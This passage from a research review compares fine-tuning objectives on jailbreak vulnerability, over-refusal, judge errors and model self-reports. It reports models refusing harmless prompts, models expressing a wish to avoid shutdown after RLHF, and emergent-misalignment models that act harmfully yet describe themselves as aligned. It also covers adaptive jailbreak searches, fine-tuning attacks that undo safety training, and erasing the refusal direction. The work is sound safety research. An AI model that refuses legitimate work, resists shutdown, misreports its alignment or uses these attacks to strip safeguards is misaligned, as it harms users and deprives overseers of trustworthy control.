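| KL-regularised | 11.5 ± 1.6 | 11.0 ± 1.7 | 12.0 ± 1.8 | 11.7 ± 1.7 |

On three of the four datasets, the rates for all six objectives are within 1.6 points of each other and all the intervals overlap. Only GSM8K shows clear differences. ORPO has the lowest rate there, but its interval (5.8 to 7.8) overlaps with SFT's (7.3 to 9.7). Overlapping intervals are weak evidence for a ranking, though they don't prove that two rates are equal.

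Vennemeyer and colleagues also write that SFT and DPO are consistently more vulnerable, particularly on the maths and engineering tasks. But SFT has the second-lowest average on GSM8K, and DPO the second-lowest on SuperGPQA. They describe KL-regularised training as limiting the growth of vulnerability, yet it has the highest average on GSM8K, with an interval entirely above SFT's. A method that starts level with the others and then rises more slowly can't have the highest average over the same budgets. The mismatch may come from differences between attacks, because the first growth curve they discuss covers only DAN. The loss they print for this method also subtracts the KL penalty instead of adding it, so minimising it would reward the model for moving away from the reference. This is probably a misprint, and the penalty was weak in any case, with a weight of 0.001.

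The same caution applies to ORPO's 8.7%, which is higher than ORPO's average of 6.8% and slightly higher than the SFT average of 8.5%. If all three figures cover the same attacks, ORPO's attack success also rose with training.

The training data also differed between objectives. Vennemeyer and colleagues included unsafe responses among the rejected ones for DPO and ORPO, but used only the task answers for SFT. ORPO's low rate on GSM8K may therefore be due to the unsafe responses in its pairs. They can't be sufficient by themselves, because DPO's pairs also contained them and DPO did no better than SFT on that dataset. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not include a run of ORPO on pairs without unsafe responses, which would separate the effect of the loss from that of the data.

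### The Dark Triad questionnaire

Vennemeyer and colleagues gave the same models a questionnaire on the Dark Triad traits. Up to medium training budgets, most changes were within the margin of error. After training on 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave more answers typical of those traits. The increase was largest after SFT but also clear after DPO and inoculation prompting. ORPO and KL-regularised training produced no statistically significant change at any budget. Training on legal reasoning caused less drift overall. Scores for toxicity, truthfulness and gender bias stayed largely stable across training objectives.

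They call the effect "latent persona drift", a name that suggests a change in some internal state. They did not measure activations, so their only evidence for such a change is the model's answers, and there are more mundane explanations for those. For example, if the original model almost always rejects statements such as "I enjoy manipulating people", any training that makes its answers less predictable will raise the score.

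A developer looking for the safest objective would choose a different one using the questionnaire than using jailbreak success rates. KL-regularised training and ORPO did best on the questionnaire, but KL-regularised training also had the highest average attack success on GSM8K. Inoculation prompting did well against attacks at large budgets but drifted on the questionnaire about as much as SFT. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that inoculation prompting helps only when a prompt resembles the misbehaviour named in training, which a personality question does not.

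### Safety data and their side effects

The results differ when the training examples are themselves about safety. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, trained five Arabic-capable models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested them on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts. After ten steps of SFT on refusals alone, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ALLaM-7B refused practically every prompt, harmless or not. Mixing in ordinary helpful answers partly restored the ability to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Models trained on the best mixtures refused 90–93% of the harmful prompts and 14–23% of the harmless ones.

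Zbib and colleagues then applied DPO to these SFT models. They trained on 20,000 pairs, half with a refusal preferred over a harmful answer and half with a helpful answer preferred over an unnecessary refusal. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused, followed by the percentage of harmful ones.

| Model | Original | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 19.4 / 86.2 | 16.5 / 92.3 | 16.3 / 88.1 |
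| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 22.6 / 92.8 | 17.9 / 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 18.6 / 92.4 | 13.7 / 89.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 22.0 / 92.8 | 31.3 / 96.2 |

The fifth model, Fanar, is missing because the study contains only an estimate for its last stage. Of the other four, three refused both harmful and harmless requests less often after DPO, while Llama refused both more often. Although the preference pairs rewarded refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, DPO mainly changed how readily each model refused overall. ALLaM's refusal rate fell by four points on harmful requests but barely fell on harmless ones.

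The same DPO data therefore pushed different models in opposite directions, as Razin and colleagues' theory allows. Zbib and colleagues did not test whether that theory explains their results, and chance may have played a part because they ran each DPO configuration only once. With an earlier version of the preference data, they did two DPO runs on Llama that were meant to differ in the order of the examples. The resulting models refused 29.5% and 74.8% of the harmless prompts. The software reshuffled the examples, so their order may not explain the gap, which could reflect how unstable DPO was on this model. Repeated SFT runs varied by about a percentage point.

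In *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also added DPO after SFT, using Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, reasoning models that write out their thinking before they answer. Each model wrote its own safety guideline from a few examples, then followed it when responding to prompts. SFT taught the model to respond this way without the guideline. DPO then used pairs of correct and incorrect responses to prompts that the SFT model still sometimes got wrong.

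On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them, DPO changed little. The 8B model gave safe responses to 87.6% of the harmful prompts, down from 90.0% after SFT, and avoided needlessly refusing 84.3% of the harmless ones, up from 83.3%. The 14B model stayed at 94.3% on the harmful prompts and gained a percentage point on the harmless ones. In one example, the SFT model reasoned that a harmless story was fine to write but then refused, whereas the DPO model wrote it.

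Results from attacks that adapt to the model were much less reassuring. Wang and colleagues used two automated searches, each allowed about 12 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. One rewrites the story or role-play around the request, and the other looks for text to append to it. The table compares the two searches' success rates with those on HarmBench, used here as a fixed set of prompts.

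| Model and training | Fixed prompts | Rewritten wrapper | Appended text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 63.0% | 76.0% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT | 41.0% | 51.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT and DPO | 41.0% | 46.0% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, original | 60.0% | 54.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, SFT | 33.0% | 28.0% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, SFT and DPO | 30.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |

The 14B model looked slightly safer after DPO on the fixed prompts, but DPO undid nearly all the protection that SFT had added against the rewritten wrappers. With 100 requests, gaps of five to seven points could easily be chance, but a gap of 23 points is about three times the standard error. Although both tests measure behaviour, only the one with rewritten wrappers showed a large change after DPO.

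### DPO on models that rarely refuse

In the Arabic and Qwen3 experiments, DPO started from models that already refused most harmful requests. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, applied DPO to a Brazilian Portuguese model of 1.72 billion parameters that complied with nearly all such requests. They tried it three times across two generations of the model, and it failed each time. The most informative run used pairs in which the rejected response was the model's own harmful answer. By the end of training, the model ranked the refusal above the harmful answer in almost every pair, but it still refused none of 16 held-out harmful prompts and none of the four training prompts they rechecked.

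Their training log lets us estimate how far the probabilities moved. DPO software usually reports a "reward", which is $\beta$ times the change in a response's log-probability. The run used $\beta = 0.1$ and ended with a reward of 0.85 for the preferred refusals and a margin of 1.03 over the harmful answers. If those numbers follow the usual convention, the log-probability of a typical preferred refusal rose by 8.5, making it about 5,000 times more likely ($e^{8.5} \approx 4{,}900$), while a typical harmful answer became about six times less likely.

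Likelihood displacement can't explain this failure, because the preferred refusals gained probability. Menezes and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between the training metric, which scores two complete, given responses, and actual behaviour, which depends on the word the model generates first. A refusal of several sentences can start out so improbable that even a 5,000-fold gain leaves it far less likely than the usual compliant openings. Much of the gain may also fall on later words, which matter only once the model has begun to refuse.

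Menezes and colleagues used SFT to train the second-generation model on 1,539 refusals, together with helpful answers and general instructions. The model then refused 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts, up from about 1–3%, and 9.2% of 184 legitimate ones. Comparing these results with DPO doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function, because the SFT data were new and the detailed DPO results come from the previous generation. The third DPO attempt did use the second-generation model, but they report no figures for it.

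The mixture of SFT data had a large effect of its own. Raising the share of general instructions from 10% to 50% reduced needless refusals from 32.4% to 5.9%, though the test used only 34 prompts. Few of the gaps between SFT and DPO in this literature are that large.

A model's weak command of a language can complicate matters further. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to handle harmful requests in Hausa, a language the model writes poorly. They used either 3,000 translated examples that people had corrected or those plus 7,000 uncorrected ones. In each case, they applied SFT and then DPO. Google's Gemini judged the results. The last column gives the language quality of the responses to harmful prompts, from 0 to 1.

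| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| SFT, corrected data | 40.5% | 0.180 | 0.238 |
| SFT and DPO, corrected data | 11.0% | 0.255 | 0.023 |
| SFT, all data | 24.5% | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| SFT and DPO, all data | 11.0% | 0.235 | 0.036 |

Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches a model how to refuse and DPO teaches it when to refuse. DPO sharply reduced false refusals, but it also returned every measure to roughly the untrained model's level. The sample responses show the same pattern. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, the model trained by SFT on corrected data refused in good Hausa, while the untrained model and both DPO models produced rambling text about the shop. When asked about a Hausa dish, the untrained model and both DPO models continued in Chinese.

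DPO therefore seems to have largely erased what the model learned from SFT. Lemofouet and colleagues point out that the DPO loss rewards preferring one response over another, not fluency, which is consistent with this explanation. But DPO also penalises departures from its reference model, normally the SFT model, so a return to the untrained model's behaviour is surprising. A software fault could produce the same numbers, for instance if the DPO stage loaded the original weights instead of the SFT weights.

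### DPO and ORPO in attack and repair

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to giving SFT, DPO and ORPO the same task. It first attacked four safety-tuned chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters by training them on up to 390 harmful questions. SFT trained the models to imitate harmful answers, while DPO and ORPO used the same answers as the preferred responses and refusals as the rejected ones. The paper tested four versions of SFT, including LoRA, that differ in which parameters training can change.

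ORPO did the most damage, and it was the only method that worked well on Gemma 2 9B, the most resistant model. SFT with LoRA needed the fewest examples, undermining the other three models with just thirteen harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues report inconsistent evidence on DPO. Their main comparison places it in the same tier as LoRA, but when they vary the number of examples, they call DPO largely ineffective at every number tested.

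They then tried to repair the damaged versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 with public safety data. In Llama 3.1, DPO restored the most safety, except where LoRA or a variant of it had done the damage. DPO also reduced the model's general ability the most. In versions of Gemma 2 that had resisted the attack, further safety training with LoRA or ORPO sometimes made the model less safe.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal between ORPO and DPO to their loss functions. ORPO's imitation term gives the model harmful text to copy, while DPO can make refusals less likely without teaching any particular harmful answer. In repair, they argue, imitation makes the model fit the wording of the safe examples too closely, and learning from comparisons between responses generalises better to new prompts. But the attack and the repair also used different datasets. The attack data contrasted harmful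 answers with formulaic refusals, while many of the safe responses in the repair data were only somewhat better than their alternatives. This difference in data alone could have caused the reversal.

Zhang and colleagues also examined the models with the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. For one question about choking someone, the later layers showed words of apology in both the original Gemma 2 and the version trained with LoRA, hesitant words such as "not" and "sure" in the DPO version, and harmful words in the ORPO version. They conclude that ORPO reorganises the model's internal processing, but one prompt can't support that conclusion. A model that is about to give a harmful answer will normally represent harmful words shortly before it writes them, whether or not its internal processing has been reorganised.

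ORPO looks like the safest objective in Vennemeyer and colleagues' study but the most dangerous one here. Both results make sense if ORPO makes a model follow the preferred responses more closely than DPO does, because those responses were correct task answers in their study and harmful ones here. The repair results fit this explanation less well, because DPO did better even though the preferred responses were safe. The two studies may also have used different losses under the name DPO, since the formula in Vennemeyer and colleagues' paper has no reference model.

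### Errors of refusal detectors and judges

Many of the gaps between SFT and DPO amount to a few percentage points, and errors in scoring can be just as large. The best measurement of this comes from Zbib and colleagues, who had two people label 300 responses without seeing the automatic labels. A third step settled their disagreements. The automatic labels came from Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, which agreed with the final human labels on 88.7% of the responses. Its errors did not cancel out:

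| Scorer | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 16.7% | 82.0% |
| People | 23.3% | 76.7% |

The classifier made the models look both safer and less prone to over-refusal than they were. The gap between the two refusal rates was about 65 points according to the classifier and 53 according to the human labels. The classifier's errors of 6.6 and 5.3 points are larger than the changes it measured when DPO followed SFT in Qwen2.5-7B (4.9 and 2.9 points). If it makes the same errors before and after DPO, they mostly cancel in the comparison. But DPO can change how a model phrases its refusals, which could change the errors, and the audit doesn't report results separately for each training stage.

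A falling refusal rate does not necessarily mean more harmful answers. Of the 44 responses in the audit that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt, 25 were harmful, nine mixed a refusal with problematic content, six were confused or irrelevant, and four steered the user towards something safe.

In the Hausa experiment, the opposite confusion made the main score useless. Lemofouet and colleagues report a refusal rate of 100% for all five models, including those that gave incoherent answers about candles. Their judge sorted responses into safe and unsafe, so incoherent answers with nothing unsafe in them counted as refusals. They recognise that the untrained model scored 100% because its Hausa was poor, and the sample responses suggest that the same is true of the DPO models.

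Errors in string matching can also make a model look worse than it is. In tests of the final Manacá model, string matching detected no refusal in 6 of 218 responses to harmful prompts. Menezes and colleagues read all six and found that four were refusals in unexpected wording and only one was a real failure. They also found that their judge, Anthropic's Claude, would not grade two of the six safety questions in another benchmark, whatever the response. The software had been leaving those questions out of the average without warning.

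Wang and colleagues found that automatic and human scores for their SFT models on WildJailbreak differed by 6.9 points on average, though both ranked the models in the same order. DPO changed the scores on that test by at most 2.4 points, which is less than that difference, so the scores can't show whether DPO helped or harmed safety.

### SFT against preference fine-tuning in general

These experiments don't show whether preference fine-tuning generally makes models safer or less safe than SFT does, partly because they make different comparisons. In the Arabic, Hausa and Qwen3 studies, DPO follows SFT, so the results concern what an extra stage adds. Zhang and colleagues apply the methods separately to the same model, which is a fairer test of the losses, but they either train a safe model to be harmful or try to repair one already trained that way. The models are small, with at most 14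 billion parameters, and most DPO results come from a single run.

Two narrower conclusions have better support. SFT on refusals can make a model refuse even if it rarely did before, but without enough helpful examples the model easily starts refusing harmless requests too. DPO, applied to a model that already refuses, tends to shift the balance between missed and needless refusals, in a direction that is hard to predict from the loss or the data. The Portuguese result suggests that DPO may achieve little if the model is very unlikely to refuse at the start, although this result comes from one small model. ORPO includes SFT in its loss, and its results differ enough from DPO's that averaging them as "preference methods" would not describe either accurately.

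## What models say about themselves after preference fine-tuning

RLHF changes what a language model says about its own views and wishes. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's models of up to 52 billion parameters on questions written by language models. After RLHF, the models expressed stronger political opinions and a stronger wish to avoid shutdown. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) also credits Perez and colleagues with finding that models endorse claims of consciousness more strongly after RLHF.

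Training can produce such a change in two ways. It can alter the state that the report is about, for example by giving the model some internal preference for staying switched on. It can also alter the policy for reporting, so that the model gives a different answer although the state is the same. If $s$ is the internal state, $x$ the question and $g$ the reporting policy, the report is

$$r = g(s, x).$$

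A questionnaire records only $r$, so its results can't show whether fine-tuning changed $s$ or $g$. The policy may even produce answers from the question alone, without using $s$. The rise in Dark Triad answers after fine-tuning could likewise come from a change in either $s$ or $g$.

Preference fine-tuning can easily change what a model says about itself, because the people who compare two answers see only the text. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) argued that current models' self-reports are spurious, both for this reason and because models imitate what people write about themselves. They proposed training models on questions about themselves that have known answers, then checking whether their self-reports stay consistent across contexts and whether plausible internal states help cause them.

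### Asking about a state that the experimenter has set

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a concept into a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed, so they knew the right answer and could check the self-report against it. The design comes from a 2025 experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, in which Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, with almost no false alarms.

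For a concept such as bread, the researchers record the residual stream at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average for 100 unrelated words. They add a multiple of the resulting vector to one layer while the model answers. They tell the model that half the trials contain an "injected thought" and ask whether it detects one and what it is about. A judge model reads the answer. The detection rate is the share of trials with an injection in which the model claims to notice something, and the false-positive rate is the share of trials without one in which it makes the same claim. Only the gap between the two rates is informative, because a model that always answered "yes" would score 100% on both.

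Gemma3-27B, a chat model from Google, detected 38% of injections on average across 500 concepts, with no false positives. It detected garlic every time but never detected silk, mirrors or irony. In one irony trial, the model denied any injected thought, then wrote that it felt a bit like a character in a philosophical joke. The vector had apparently changed what the model wrote without changing its report. The absence of false positives covers only trials that the prompt numbered 1 to 10. When the prompt announced trial 30, the model reliably but falsely reported an injected thought about apples.

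The base version of Gemma3-27B claimed to detect something in about 40% of trials whether or not there was an injection, so some later stage of training must have made the claim depend on the injection. To find out which stage, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released a checkpoint after each one. After SFT, the model still made many false claims and did not distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. After DPO, which came before reinforcement learning, false positives fell to about zero and the model still detected injections at a moderate rate.

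### Which part of DPO matters

Macar and colleagues then trained the OLMo SFT checkpoint further in several ways, using LoRA and the same 5,000 preference pairs. The table gives the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, in percentage points, and the share of injections that the model both detected and named.

| Further training | Detection minus false positives | Detected and named |
|---|---|---|
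| None (SFT checkpoint) | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| SFT on preferred responses | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| SFT on preferred responses, with KL penalty | −15.6 | 4.8% |
| DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| DPO without a reference model | +12.8 | 5.8% |
| Another contrastive loss, with KL penalty | +14.3 | 6.8% |
| DPO with preferences assigned at random | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| DPO with preferences reversed | −21.8 | 1.0% |

The effect seems to come from the contrast between better and worse responses. Removing the reference model made little difference, and adding a KL penalty to SFT didn't help. DPO failed when the labels were random, so the pairs alone were not enough. DPO also worked when applied directly to the base model, with a gap of 8.4 points.

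The negative numbers mean that a model claimed to detect an injection more often when there was none than when there was one. The scoring may explain part of this, since injections can make a model incoherent and the judge counted incoherent answers as failures to detect. Much of DPO's advantage comes from preventing false claims. OLMo's official DPO checkpoint detected and named only 3.5% of the concepts, fewer than the model with extra SFT on preferred responses. Its gap was still +9.8 points because it almost never claimed to detect an injection when there was none.

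DPO produced detection only under some settings. With $\beta = 0.5$ instead of 0.1, the OLMo gap was −0.3. On the Gemma3-27B base model, the best DPO run reached only +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's own chat version, and $\beta = 0.1$ gave −4.9. The subject of the training data mattered less. Every category of preference data that Macar and colleagues tried produced a positive gap on OLMo, from 3.8 points for safety data to 14.9 for multilingual data. Detection therefore doesn't seem to depend on training examples about safety or about the model's own nature.

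SFT on ordinary assistant responses did not teach detection here, but it can do so if the examples demonstrate detection. Macar and colleagues added a single vector to the output of one MLP layer in Gemma3-27B and trained it on correct answers to the injection question. Detection rose by 75 points on 100 concepts not used in training, still without false positives. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) used SFT to teach a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to identify which of ten sentences contained an injection. Its average accuracy rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%.

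The experimenter supplies the state at every checkpoint, so DPO can't have created it. DPO changed how much the answer depends on that state. In the notation above, it altered $g$ in a way that made the report more accurate. This change is also inside the model, but it concerns how the model produces the report and need not affect how it represents bread or garlic.

### Evidence carriers and gates

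Macar and colleagues looked for the components that produce the answer in Gemma3-27B. Individual attention heads contributed little. The MLP in layer 45 had the largest effect, so they examined the MLP layers with transcoders. A transcoder approximates a layer using many features, each active on only some inputs.

Some features, called gates, push the answer towards "No". They are most active when there is no injection and become less active as an injection grows stronger, whether the experimenter adds the concept vector or subtracts it. Hundreds of thousands of other features, called "evidence carriers", each become more active as the model's activations move further in a particular direction. Carriers lie mostly in the layers just after the injection, and they suppress the gates in later layers. Once the gates are suppressed enough, the model no longer defaults to "No" and can report a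 detection.

Interventions support this account. When the researchers reset the strongest gates during an injection to their values from a run without one, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied gate values from runs with an injection into runs without one, the model reported an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. Silencing the carriers roughly doubled the strongest gate's activity. No small group of carriers was essential, which suggests that the model adds up many weak signals.

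The strongest gate responded to injections much less clearly in the base model than in the chat model, so post-training appears to have developed the mechanism. The evidence about gates comes from Gemma, for which suitable transcoders exist and whose developers used their own training recipe. The evidence about DPO comes from OLMo, so it does not show that DPO builds the gates. Macar and colleagues say they did not identify how post-training causes the shift.

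### Removing refusal raises detection

Refusal training may teach a model to deny having thoughts at all. Macar and colleagues tested this by erasing the refusal direction from Gemma3-27B, following Arditi and colleagues. They used a weaker concept injection because the altered model became incoherent at higher strengths. The model's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the share of concepts it both detected and named rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Four other models of 8 to 32 billion parameters also improved, though OLMo-3.1-32B hardly did at the same strength. Erasing a random direction of the same size mostly had no such effect.

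Erasing the refusal direction left the gates' usual pattern intact, so the direction seems to suppress the "yes" separately from the gates. A model can detect a disturbance and still deny it because of a habit learned in safety training, and a developer who believed the denial would draw the wrong conclusion about the model's internals.

Erasing refusal also raised the false positive rate from zero to 7.3%. That rate is tolerable when half the trials contain an injection, but if only one conversation in a hundred contained one, about nine in ten of the model's reports of an injection would be false alarms.

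### Does an injection just make the model say "yes"?

The most obvious objection is that any added vector might push the model towards "yes". A false-positive rate of zero doesn't rule this out, because trials without an injection contain no added vector. If any vector did have this effect, the model would still appear to distinguish the two kinds of trial perfectly.

Hahami and colleagues checked this on Llama-3.1-8B with questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. They measured how much an injection raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" on these questions and on the question about an injected thought. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, and their average difference was indistinguishable from zero. In this model, the apparent detection was entirely due to a general shift towards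 "yes". *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports the same problem in the same model. Lindsey had asked Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 similar control questions and found no increase in "yes" answers, so the problem may be specific to some models.

A general push towards "yes" can't help a model choose among numbered sentences, so Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of several sentences and asked which one it was, or injected it into two sentences at different strengths and asked which was stronger. At the best layer and strength, the 8-billion-parameter Llama picked the right sentence out of five about 88% of the time. Averaged over all settings, its accuracy was much weaker, at 16.8% with ten sentences, where chance is 10%, and 44.1% when comparing strengths, where chance is 50%. Information about which sentence received the concept is therefore available to the model under favourable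 conditions, even though its yes/no answers were worthless. These tests can't establish that the model monitors its own states, because a strongly disturbed sentence might draw more attention and make its number the more likely answer.

For Gemma3-27B, Macar and colleagues ruled out the simplest form of the objection, that some concept vectors happen to point along a single "yes" direction. They split each vector into the part along the direction that best separates detected from undetected concepts and the remainder. Replacing the first part of detected concepts' vectors with that of an undetected concept reduced detection from 66% to 39%, but replacing the remainder instead reduced it almost as much, to 44%. They also subtracted one detected concept's vector from another's and injected the result, then its opposite. Both injections triggered detection in 23% of pairs, which a single "yes"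 direction could not explain.

These tests do not rule out a broader version of the objection. Many of the gates also respond to text in or just before negative answers to other questions, so a large disturbance might make the model less likely to answer "No" in general. That would also produce a nonlinear effect along many directions, as the experiments found, but the effect would not be specific to questions about the model itself.

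Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what the models are detecting. They ran trials with an injection, trials without one, and trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection in the prompt-only trials too, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. The models may therefore be detecting something unusual in their current state, whatever its cause. Such a report still depends on the model's internals but carries less information than its wording suggests.

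Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which a model learns to predict labels derived from its own activations. A simple classifier given only the input embeddings did as well as the model. When the researchers defined the labels so that they were no longer related to the meaning of the text, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label. A model can therefore describe its own state correctly by using information in the prompt.

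### A denial that the middle layers contradict

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a case in which a signal present earlier in the network does not show in the final answer. They injected a concept vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the vector before asking about it. The model could detect the injection only through what it had stored about the earlier tokens. The researchers had fixed the text of that first part, so its wording could not reveal the injection.

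When asked plainly, the model almost always denied the injection, which raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. But the logit lens showed a signal around layer 48 of 64, and by layers 58 to 62 the probability of "yes" approached 100% in runs with an injection. The last two or three layers then greatly reduced it. Adding a document to the prompt that explained how a model might access its earlier states raised the final probability to 39.9% in runs with an injection, compared with 0.8% in runs without one.

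The signal also contained information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured this as mutual information, which is zero if the model's choices are unrelated to the concept and 3.17 bits if they identify it perfectly. Mutual information rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits with the document and reached 1.66 bits with the most favourable prompt. Even then, the model never identified cats or bread, but general noise can't account for the concepts it did identify.

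The injection barely changed answers to control questions about plain facts. But on control questions that were confusing for the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it raised "yes" by as much as 26 points, sometimes more than on the question about the injection. Some of the effect may therefore be a push towards "yes" that appears only when the model is uncertain.

Accuracy varied with the prompt in ways that are hard to reconcile with a stable ability. It was highest, at 84%, when meaningless filler text preceded a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient. An accurate description of the procedure gave 50%, which is chance, and adding the explanatory document raised this to 70%. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the same document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%. The experiment shows that a model's answer can stay "no" despite a large change in the layers before the output.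 It can't show whether preference fine-tuning caused the suppression in the last layers, because all these models had finished their post-training.

### Trained denial in 115 models

*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) surveys what 115 models from more than 25 providers say about their own experience, using about 40 conversations per model. The model first names a creative-writing prompt it would choose purely for its own enjoyment, then writes the piece. Finally, it describes the texture of its thinking during the task and rates that thinking on 16 scales, such as "automatic" to "intentional". A judge model records whether the surveyed model denies having preferences in the first step or experience in the last.

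Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations and denied having experience in 18.0%. For 84 of the 115 models, neither rate exceeded 25%. A few models' denial rates changed sharply within the conversation, including GPT-5.1's, which went from 5% to 85%, and Kimi-K2.5's, which went from 2.5% to 100%. Models that denied preferences at the start were far more likely to deny experience at the end.

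DeTure interprets the denials as a failure of alignment, arguing that if a model chooses prompts yet says it has no preferences, training has taught it to misreport itself, so its reports about its intentions or safety deserve less trust too. The survey is not enough to support this conclusion. It covers only finished models and doesn't compare any of them before and after a stage of training, so it can't separate the effects of RLHF and SFT. Choosing a prompt when asked to is also weak evidence of a preference, since a model must write something. The instructions for the final questionnaire also cite research on introspection, which could encourage some answers over others.

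Šekrst agrees that trained denials are poor evidence about experience but notes that the survey does not establish which stage of training produced them. In Šekrst's view, a self-report is evidence for a state only if "I" refers to the system that produces the sentence and the state helps to cause the report. Trained affirmations fail this test as readily as trained denials, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss a model's denials as products of training but believe its affirmations.

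To trace the denials, Šekrst asked OLMo 2 1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, the same questions after each stage of its training. The table covers ten questions about inner life, each asked 25 times.

| Response | Base | SFT | DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims an inner life when asked directly | 30.0% | 25.2% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| Denies it when asked directly | 41.2% | 44.0% | 61.2% | 58.8% |
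| Denies it after a prompt saying it has none | 53.6% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% |

DPO halved the model's claims of an inner life. Results from other prompts suggest that this reflects a change in what the model reports about itself, rather than in how it represents itself. When prompted to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, the model claimed to be conscious in 3 of 25 attempts after SFT and in 19 of 25 at the end of training. Without the chat template, the standard formatting that marks whose turn it is, the final model claimed an inner life in 32.4% of cases, close to the base model's rate.

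The denials probably come from the training text. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in a corpus close to the one used for pretraining, about 2,700 times in the SFT data and 4,900 times in the preference data. Šekrst concedes that knowing where a sentence came from doesn't rule out that an internal state contributes to it. The study measured outputs and training text, not activations, and its model is far smaller than most in the survey.

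### Harmful models that describe themselves as safe

Self-reports would be most useful to developers if they revealed bad conduct. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested whether they do in models that show emergent misalignment. This occurs when training on a narrow kind of harmful material makes a model harmful more generally. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six such datasets, including insecure code and bad medical advice. These models were not preference-tuned on the harmful data, so the results show how self-reports can differ from conduct, but not how DPO or RLHF affects either.

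Researchers gave each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and had it choose the one it resembled more. They also had it answer 350 questions ten times each and counted the questions that received at least one harmful answer. Models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice or bad medical advice chose the misaligned description in 96–100% of trials and gave harmful answers to 87–93% of the questions. Models trained on security or legal advice gave harmful answers to 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively, but chose the aligned description every time. The model trained on insecure code also chose the aligned description every time and gave harmful answers to 65% of the questions.

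The models that described themselves as aligned also tended not to identify their harmful answers as their own. When the insecure-code model had to pick its own response from a pair, it chose correctly 97% of the time if the response was harmless and 14% if it was harmful. Fine-tuning still moved the models' self-ratings towards misalignment. On a separate scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the three models that chose the aligned description rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 before fine-tuning.

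Weckauff and colleagues also found one direction in the activations that tracks harmful behaviour and another that tracks self-assessment, and the two were nearly perpendicular in every model. They take this as preliminary evidence that the model encodes the two separately. The evidence is modest because unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular. It would be more convincing to show that changing the activations along one direction does not affect the behaviour tracked by the other. Accurate self-reports also need careful interpretation. A model that has learned to play a malicious character can call itself misaligned because such a character would, without using any information about its own conduct.

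### When a changed report is evidence of a changed representation

A new self-report supports the idea of a new internal state only if a change in reporting policy would have been unlikely to produce the same words. Writing $\Delta r$ for the change in the report, the strength of the evidence is the ratio

$$\frac{P(\Delta r \mid \text{the state changed})}{P(\Delta r \mid \text{only the reporting policy changed})}.$$

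When preference data contain thousands of stock phrases about being an AI, denials are likely to rise whether fine-tuning changed the model's internal states or only taught it the wording, so the likelihood ratio between these explanations is close to one. The same problem weakens the 2022 results as evidence of a real wish to avoid shutdown, since RLHF can directly reward the wording of such statements. The ratio is higher when the training data are unrelated to the report. For example, DPO on multilingual data improved OLMo-3.1-32B's detection of an internal state, but the experimenter had introduced that state, and training changed how it influenced the answer.

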